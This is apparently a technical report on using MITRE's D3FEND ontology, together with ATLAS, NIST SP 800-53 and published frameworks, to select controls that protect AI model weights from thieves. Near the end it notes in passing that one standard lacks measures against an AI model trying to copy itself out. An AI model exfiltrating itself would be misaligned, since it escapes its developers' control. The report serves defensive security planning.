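Like checkpoints, some software updates and archived records shouldn't change, so Model Checkpoint passes the test less clearly than GPU Memory does. D3FEND could instead add a general class for files that never change after a program writes them, with checkpoints as one kind. That class would be useful to backup administrators as well as AI developers. D3FEND for OT similarly introduced Runtime Variable and Time Series Database, neither of which is specific to factories.

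Untrusted Prompt Text is harder to define because the class depends on where a text came from, so the same sentence can be trusted in one place and untrusted in another. D3FEND's classes mostly describe what an object is, though the existing class Inbound Internet Network Traffic also depends on origin.

The direction of the inference suggests attaching a defence to the broadest class for which it makes sense, so that it applies to more attacks, and an attack to the narrowest class that is always accurate, so that both specific and general defences apply to it. For example, File Encryption belongs on File. An attack that runs code on loading belongs on Pickled Checkpoint, because Model Checkpoint also includes Safetensors files, which can't run code.

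Private extensions should keep their own prefix, such as `ex:` above, so that an update to D3FEND doesn't overwrite them. After each release, the developer has to check that the `d3f:` classes still exist under the same names and rerun the queries. If MITRE later adds its own class for checkpoints, one `owl:equivalentClass` statement can link it to the private class, and the old restrictions keep working.

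### Other ontologies of AI threats

AI developers could also look for these classes in other ontologies. ETSI, a European standards body, published an *AI Threat Ontology* in 2022 that describes how threats, the agents behind them and the assets at risk relate. The same year, Golpayegani, Pandit and Lewis presented *AIRO*, an ontology that describes AI risks in terms from the draft EU AI Act and ISO's risk management standards. It has classes for an AI system, its purpose, its risks and the measures that control them.

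Both are more abstract than D3FEND. An engineer could use *AIRO* to record that a system risks harming a group of people and that some measure reduces that risk. It isn't designed to show that File Integrity Monitoring acts on the same object as an attack on a checkpoint, which D3FEND's inference needs. But because *AIRO* covers purpose and consequences, it can describe how much a particular model matters, which D3FEND can't. A developer could link each checkpoint in a D3FEND diagram to an *AIRO* description of the system that uses it, and sort the attacks by consequence. This is hard for a small team to justify because keeping two vocabularies consistent takes work.

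The closest alternative is ATLAS, which describes attacks on AI in detail, but its data is a poor substitute for an ontology of artifacts. The entry for Acquire Public AI Artifacts (AML.T0002) mentions the software stack, training and test data, and model configurations and parameters, but only in a paragraph of prose. Its structured fields hold items such as dates, platforms and identifiers, and none of them lists the artifacts, so software has no link to follow to "training data". Somebody mapping ATLAS to D3FEND would have to read each description and choose the classes, much as MITRE's team did for ATT&CK.

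The ATLAS `maturity` field could help decide where to start. It grades each technique as Feasible, Demonstrated or Realized, and Realized means that the technique has appeared in real attacks on AI systems. Exploit Public-Facing Application and LLM Prompt Injection are both Realized, while the sub-technique for reading journals and conference papers is only Feasible. Mapping the Realized techniques first would focus the work on attacks already in use. Exploit Public-Facing Application would take minutes to map, because the restrictions already exist under T1190. LLM Prompt Injection would need new classes before anyone could write useful restrictions for it.

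## Choosing controls at an AI developer

Adding the missing classes would fill many of D3FEND's empty results, but a security team would still have to make most of its decisions after using D3FEND to list possible defences. Its budget is limited, so it has to decide which attackers to plan for and estimate how much each defence would cost and how much it would slow research.

### From a diagram to a shortlist

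A team can use D3FEND in six steps:

1. Draw the system, including the accounts, jobs and networks around the weights.
2. Give each part a D3FEND class, and note which matches are broad or absent.
3. Add the attacker's steps in order, from first access to the goal.
4. Collect the defences that D3FEND infers for each step.
5. Discard the defences that don't fit.
6. Rank the rest.

MITRE's browser-based diagram editor, D3FEND CAD, does part of this work. It stores the system as a graph, with separate node types for objects, people, attacks, countermeasures and notes.

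| Step | What D3FEND CAD does | What the team has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Draw the system | Supplies the nodes and arrows | Whether the diagram includes every copy of the weights |
| Assign classes | Offers a searchable tree of classes | Which class fits best, such as File or Executable File for a pickle checkpoint |
| Add attack steps | Offers ATT&CK techniques as nodes | Which attacks are realistic |
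| Collect defences | Lists the inferred defences for an attack | Where to look when the list is empty |
| Discard | Nothing | Whether each defence suits the object and the attacker |
| Rank | Plots attacks by scores that the user enters | Attacker strength, effectiveness, cost and effect on research |

Suppose the team diagrams an attack in which someone uses a researcher's stolen cloud account to steal a checkpoint. It adds nodes for the account, the bucket and the checkpoint, then four attack nodes for logging in, listing the bucket, reading the file and sending it out. MITRE advises using one node per object, because a reader can't tell whether a duplicate node represents the same object or a different version of it. It also advises joining attack steps with the standard relation `precedes`. The team can record the checkpoint's size as a property of its node, and a rule such as "only conversion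 jobs read this bucket" as a note, but neither changes which defences the editor lists.

Right-clicking three of the attack nodes should bring up defences. The node for reading the file (T1530) has none, as described for checkpoint stores. The team should find defences for that step in ATT&CK's own mitigations and the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's mappings, or choose techniques by hand.

The editor can also check the team's arrows against the ontology, colouring an arrow green if the ontology implies the relation and red if it doesn't. An arrow showing that Data from Cloud Storage `accesses` the bucket is correct but should turn red, because D3FEND lacks that restriction. Red may also mean that the engineer chose the wrong class or verb, so somebody has to look at each red arrow. Finding gaps in D3FEND this way is one of the better reasons to use the tool, because the team learns which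 of its results rest on missing data before it relies on them.

The list gets longer with every attack step, and D3FEND doesn't put it in order. The editor has a tab for SPARQL queries, which can at least count how many steps each defence is linked to:

```
SELECT ?defence (COUNT(DISTINCT ?attack) AS ?steps) WHERE {
  VALUES ?attack { d3f:T1078.004 d3f:T1619 d3f:T1530 d3f:T1567.002 }
  ?attack  rdfs:subClassOf [ owl:onProperty ?attackRelation ;
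                             owl:someValuesFrom ?target ] .
  ?target  rdfs:subClassOf* ?artifact .
  ?defence rdfs:subClassOf [ owl:onProperty ?defenceRelation ;
                             owl:someValuesFrom ?artifact ] .
  ?defence rdfs:subClassOf* d3f:DefensiveTechnique .
}
GROUP BY ?defence
ORDER BY DESC(?steps)
```

The first line inside the query names the four attack steps, and the last two lines group the results and put the highest counts first. The count favours general defences, because a technique attached to a broad class turns up against many steps. A defence that blocks only one step scores 1, even if the thief can't avoid that step. MITRE has not yet given T1530 an artifact, so it adds nothing to any score, and the query undervalues the controls that protect the read. The query is a quick way to sort a long list before reading it, but its ranking is a poor basis for choosing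 controls.

The fifth step removes many defences, because only 16 of the 40 rated in earlier sections were useful. Many of the others fail for simple reasons that an engineer can spot in a minute.

### What the ranking has to weigh

The editor's risk matrix ranks attacks, not defences, and has no score for how well a countermeasure works. A general catalogue such as D3FEND arguably can't rank defences either, because the best control against a careless criminal may be useless against an intelligence agency. The team therefore has to use other sources to decide which attackers to plan for.

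The most widely used source for AI developers is the 2024 RAND report on protecting model weights, by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues. According to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the security company Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the report, the report identifies 38 attack vectors and estimates how feasible each one is for attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals to well-resourced states. It also defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5. The speaker in *Security*, a talk on the website of the research group FAR.AI, describes SL1 as enough to stop amateurs, SL3 as aimed at cybercrime groups or insiders, and SL5 as meant for a developer that is a state's priority target.

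A team can use those estimates to choose attacks in the third step of the procedure, and again in the ranking. If it plans for SL3, it can set aside vectors that only a state could use. D3FEND has no comparable estimates, because it represents an attack the same way regardless of who carries it out.

The choice of controls depends heavily on the attackers they are meant to stop, and two published documents address very different ones. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the company's security for the release of Claude Opus 4. Its threat model covers hacktivists, criminal groups, corporate spies, ordinary insiders and untargeted state campaigns, but excludes states that specifically target the company and insiders with access to the weights. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft from a non-profit called the SL5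 Task Force, addresses the strongest attackers. It assumes an operation comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion.

| Control | Anthropic, May 2025 | Thiergart and colleagues, March 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Second approver for access to weights | A colleague approves each request, and permission expires | At least one approver has the highest level of vetting, and cryptography or software enforces the rule |
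| Only approved software may run | On employees' devices | On every machine with direct access to the weights, after testing and signing, with no interactive coding |
| Limit on outbound data | Preliminary limits, which the company plans to tighten | A physical limit on bandwidth, with larger transfers on encrypted drives |
| Network | Segmented | No connection to outside networks |

If D3FEND has a technique for a row, it would assign the same one to both versions. A developer that reports "we use Executable Allowlisting" could mean on laptops or across the whole cluster that handles its model weights, and where the control applies matters more than the technique's name.

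Effectiveness is harder to judge because the publications that recommend these controls don't measure it either. Anthropic says industry experience has shown that software allowlisting is particularly effective, but gives no figures. It also reports that outside auditors suggested important improvements to its first design, which is a modest sign that the process works. Thiergart and colleagues require developers to screen outside data for attacks on models, but say in the same passage that the best available screening is insufficient against sophisticated attackers. That warning is more useful to a buyer than the technique's name. D3FEND's articles contain some warnings of this kind, but its inferred links don't.

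A control's effect on research speed depends on how narrowly the developer applies it. If 300 researchers each ask to read weights twice a day and wait ten minutes for a second person to approve, they lose 100 hours a day between them. If their jobs read the weights under their own accounts and only exports need approval, ten requests a day add up to less than two hours of waiting. Both versions are the same control in D3FEND's terms, but researchers will look for ways around the first.

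The SL5 draft applies this approach to a whole network. It sets the strictest rules for "Weight Enclaves", the systems that handle the most sensitive weights directly, and lets experiments run under looser rules elsewhere on the protected network. Even so, according to the draft, training spread over several sites may prove infeasible, since sites could exchange large amounts of data only on physical drives.

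Lead time can also change how a developer ranks controls. Thiergart and colleagues put shielded buildings and special hardware first because a developer can't add them at short notice, though a ranking by benefit for the money might put them last. They say that hardware security features take years to develop and that a customer has to talk to chip vendors while the chip is still in design. Work on an expensive control that takes three years may therefore have to start before work on a cheap one that takes an afternoon.

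### Published controls that D3FEND has and lacks

The procedure selects the D3FEND defences that fit an AI developer. The reverse test checks whether D3FEND includes the controls that developers and their advisers have published. A third source of such controls, RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), proposes purpose-built sites at SL5 with strict partitions and data diodes, which let data flow in only one direction.

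The ratings work the same way as those for artifact classes. A control is rated an exact match if D3FEND has a technique for that same control, a broad match if it has a more general technique that includes the control, and absent if it has no usable technique.

| Published control | Source | Closest D3FEND technique | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on the rate of outbound data | Anthropic; Thiergart and colleagues | Outbound Traffic Filtering (D3-OTF), which blocks connections instead of slowing them | Absent |
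| Second person approves access to weights | Anthropic; Thiergart and colleagues | Access Mediation (D3-AMED) | Broad |
| Fewer systems that hold weights | Anthropic | Data Inventory (D3-DI), which only finds the copies | Absent |
| Confidential computing with attestation | Thiergart and colleagues | Hardware-based Process Isolation (D3-HBPI) and TPM Boot Integrity (D3-TBI) | Broad |
| Only approved software may run | Anthropic; Thiergart and colleagues | Executable Allowlisting | Exact |
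| Signed code changes with extra reviews | Anthropic | None | Absent |
| Honeypots | Anthropic | Decoy Environment (D3-DE) | Exact |
| Air-gapped network | Thiergart and colleagues | Network Isolation (D3-NI) | Broad |
| Data diodes | RAND | Directional Network Link | Exact |
| Screening outside data for attacks on models | Thiergart and colleagues | Content Validation (D3-CV) | Broad |
| Double doors that admit one person at a time | Thiergart and colleagues | Physical Access Mediation | Broad |
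| Vetting staff in five tiers | Thiergart and colleagues | None | Absent |

Three of the 12 controls have an exact match in D3FEND, five have a broad match and four have none. This sample understates D3FEND's coverage because it favours controls that are unusual or specific to AI. Anthropic says it added more than 100 controls, and describes many of them as established practice, such as multi-factor authentication, encryption and network segmentation. D3FEND covers most of those well. Of the main controls it describes, Anthropic calls only the outbound cap "more unique, experimental", and D3FEND has no match for it.

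D3FEND lacks four of the controls, for different reasons. A bandwidth cap is an ordinary technical defence that MITRE could add. D3FEND has a relation called `limits`, but it is defined as stopping something beyond a set point, and a cap only slows a transfer. A team could draw the new technique in D3FEND CAD, which can export an extension file for submission to MITRE.

Keeping weights on fewer systems is harder to express in D3FEND. A D3FEND technique acts on an object by encrypting, watching or restricting it, while this control keeps the object off most systems. The control isn't unusual, since Anthropic's older baseline standard already required strict rules on copies of weights and limited their storage to approved systems. But nothing in an attack diagram would suggest it, so the engineer has to notice that the diagram shows weights on too many systems.

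Code review is mostly a rule about who must approve a change, while D3FEND's source code techniques cover how to write code safely. D3FEND excludes staff vetting by design, which is reasonable for an ontology of digital objects but a serious limitation for a developer worried about spies. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help.

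D3FEND covers physical controls better than one might expect from a catalogue of digital defences. MITRE added Physical Access Mediation, locks and one-way links while extending D3FEND to factories, but they are also useful in AI data centres.

D3FEND's seven tactics also work as a quick checklist for a developer's own controls. Anthropic's published measures mostly fall under Harden, Isolate, Detect and Deceive. None falls under Restore, which covers returning a file or system to a known good state. That makes sense in a report about theft, since nobody can make a stolen file secret again. But a developer that copied only these measures would have no way to recover from tampering.

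RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) identifies 44 attack vectors against the techniques and know-how that make models better. RAND notes that, unlike weights, these insights generally can't be isolated as a single digital artifact, because they are spread over code, documents, messages and people's heads. An attacker may need only a short conversation or a look at a screen to get one. A D3FEND query can find controls for the code repository and the document store separately, but it can't represent an idea that is in both.

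### NIST's catalogue as a bridge

Several of these publications refer to SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls. Anthropic says its security programme incorporates standards from it. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) advises developers to protect unreleased weights with NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a rough equivalent such as SP 800-172, or the SP 800-53 baseline for high-impact systems. The SL5 draft is an overlay on SP 800-53, so it adds requirements to some existing controls and leaves the rest unchanged.

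MITRE's *Mappings* includes a table that maps SP 800-53 Revision 5 controls to D3FEND techniques. A second table does the same for the US Defense Information Systems Agency's Control Correlation Identifiers, which split broad requirements into single, checkable statements.

A developer that adopts the SL5 draft could use the bridge like this:

1. It starts from a control such as CM-7(5), which allows only approved software to run.
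2. It looks up the D3FEND technique in MITRE's table. Executable Allowlisting is the closest in purpose.
3. It adds that technique to a diagram in D3FEND CAD as a countermeasure and asks for the attacks it can address.
4. It turns those attacks into tests.

Mapping a NIST control to D3FEND techniques gives the developer a list of attacks to try against the control, which the NIST text doesn't provide, but it loses the details of the developer's own policy. NIST writes many of its controls with blanks for the organization to fill in. AC-4, on information flow, leaves the policy itself blank, and Thiergart and colleagues fill it with a rule that all outside data must stay in a separate staging area until it passes screening. D3FEND's techniques have no such blanks, so a strict version of a control and a lax one map to the same technique. The developer should keep the filled-in text beside the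 technique, perhaps as a note in the diagram.

Mapping AC-3(2) to D3FEND also loses detail. This NIST control requires two people to authorise sensitive actions, but the nearest D3FEND technique by purpose, Access Mediation, covers any check on a request. An auditor who worked back from Access Mediation to NIST could find a dozen access controls and miss the one that requires a second person's approval.

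A second mapping links NIST controls directly to attacks. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Published Projects* describes more than 6,300 links between SP 800-53 and ATT&CK. These links don't go through artifacts, so they can cover attacks for which D3FEND returns nothing, such as theft from cloud storage. However, the Center's *NIST 800-53 MAPPING SCOPE* includes only technical and operational controls, leaving out management controls, which often concern an organization's own policies. The list is also at least as long as D3FEND's.

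For most developers, a NIST baseline is a better starting point than a blank D3FEND diagram. A baseline is a preselected set of controls, and a company that has put the high-impact one in place will already have implemented many of D3FEND's generic results, so it can focus on the few that are new. The baseline alone isn't enough, though. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* reviews widely used standards for gaps in protection against well-resourced states and sophisticated insiders who want to steal weights, sabotage training or exploit the hardware.

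### Lists that already select or rank controls

ATLAS has its own mitigations, which fill some of the gaps in D3FEND. D3FEND returns nothing for model extraction, while ATLAS recommends limiting the number of queries and reducing the detail in a model's outputs. Neither fully prevents distillation spread over thousands of accounts, but both at least concern the model. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that a project with 16 companies added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and more than ten mitigations, and that ATLAS now has monthly releases. The ATLAS website lets users filter techniques by maturity, which helps them rank attacks, but the mitigations are not ranked.

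MITRE's SAFE-AI, an April 2025 framework, is closer to a selection method. It divides an AI system into its environment, platform, models and data, and links threats to each part with SP 800-53 controls. NIST is developing similar guidance. In August 2025 it published a concept paper proposing a series of SP 800-53 overlays for AI, including one for AI developers. In December 2025 it released a preliminary draft of its Cyber AI Profile, which applies the Cybersecurity Framework to AI and proposes which of the framework's outcomes to prioritize.

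| List | What it selects or ranks | Version or date | Link to D3FEND |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND's security levels | Controls for five strengths of attacker | 2024, with related reports in July and August 2026 | None direct |
| SL5 draft | Controls that take years to prepare | Version 0.1, March 2026 | Through SP 800-53 |
| ATLAS mitigations | Measures against each AI attack, unranked | Monthly releases | Through ATT&CK counterparts, where they exist |
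| SAFE-AI | Controls for each part of an AI system | April 2025 | Through SP 800-53 |
| NIST's AI overlays | Controls for each type of AI use | Concept paper, August 2025 | Through SP 800-53 |
| Cyber AI Profile | Outcomes, with proposed priorities | Preliminary draft, December 2025 | Indirect, through the framework's references to SP 800-53 |

RAND's levels come closest to giving a developer an order of priority, but the preface to RAND's report on algorithmic insights calls the framework "descriptive rather than prescriptive" and leaves each organization to weigh the value of what it protects against the cost. The SL5 draft covers only part of SL5, and most controls from existing high-security baselines still apply. It also contains no measures aimed specifically at an AI model that tries to copy itself out, although it predicts that such measures would overlap heavily with defences against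 spies.

Separate MITRE projects partly make up for D3FEND's lack of rankings. *A Threat-Informed Community is Necessary for Defense to Function* (Sundar, 2026) describes plans to score ATT&CK techniques by how common they are in public threat reports and how much defenders can do about them. It also describes INFORM, which assesses a whole security programme and weighs the defensive value of each recommendation against the effort it takes. Neither ranks D3FEND techniques. The attack scores are still useful in the third step of the procedure, because a team that uses them to narrow 50 attacks to ten has far fewer defences to sort. However, scores based on public reports will be low for attacks on model weights, because victims have published few reports of them.

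### Products, machine-readable results and upkeep

D3FEND's strongest practical benefit is its vocabulary. If two vendors of "AI workload protection" have to state which D3FEND techniques they implement, the buyer can see at once whether the products do the same job. MITRE's *D3FEND Resources* lists a tool that extracts D3FEND techniques from pasted text and shows the related ATT&CK techniques, so the buyer can try it on a brochure. A vendor can claim a technique with little justification, but the comparison is good enough to decide which products to test.

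The results are also easy to process. MITRE publishes the techniques as a spreadsheet, offers a public API, and lets users export query results from the diagram editor. A developer with hundreds of services could generate a list of controls for each from its inventory, compare it with the controls in place, and flag the differences. But if an attack has no artifacts in D3FEND, a script will report no missing controls for it, and a dashboard will show it in green. The script should treat an empty result as "unknown" and send it to a person.

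After the first diagram, most of the work is upkeep. MITRE released four versions of the ontology between 16 December 2025 and 31 August 2026. On 1 April 2026, a day after releasing version 1.4.0, MITRE corrected the downloadable ontology files, so anyone who had downloaded them on the first day needed to download them again. Version 1.3.0 changed how MITRE forms technique identifiers, which can break saved queries. The attack catalogues also change, ATT&CK twice a year and ATLAS monthly, so D3FEND's copy of ATLAS is usually out of date.

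Some of MITRE's own pages are also out of date. MITRE's *ATT&CK Mitigations to D3FEND Technique Mappings* lists no D3FEND techniques for Application Developer Guidance. A comment there says that a future release will add techniques for hardening source code, but MITRE added them in December 2024. The table on the preview site has the same comment. A developer who relied on either copy would conclude that D3FEND has no such techniques.

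A team can keep the work manageable by saving its diagram and queries, rerunning them after each release and reading only the differences. Each rerun might take an engineer a day or two for the four systems described here. That adds little work for a large developer whose security department already reviews its controls, but a start-up with two security engineers would gain more from implementing the controls that Anthropic and RAND have already described.

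### Who uses it, and how a developer could test it

Anthropic's report names the frameworks it draws on, including ATT&CK for modelling threats, RAND's report on model weights, and SP 800-53 for controls, but not D3FEND. This is weak evidence about what Anthropic's engineers use day to day, because the report summarises familiar measures briefly and doesn't list all of the company's controls. It does show that a developer can publicly explain a detailed security programme for model weights without mentioning D3FEND.

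The share of useful defences measures how well D3FEND's results fit an AI developer's systems, by one set of judgements, but not whether a team that uses D3FEND ends up better protected than one that doesn't. A developer could test that on a small scale by giving two groups of engineers with similar experience the same system diagram and budget. One group chooses defences with D3FEND and the other with its normal method. A red team then tries the same attacks against both designs, and the developer records how many succeed, how long each takes and how soon anyone notices.

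The result would depend heavily on who was in each group, so a single trial would prove little, but it would still help the developer decide how much of D3FEND to keep using. If the group with D3FEND chose a control that the others had overlooked, and that control stopped an attack, the developer would have a reason to keep the diagram up to date. If both groups chose the same controls and D3FEND only added hours of work, the developer could keep the vocabulary for talking to vendors and drop the rest.
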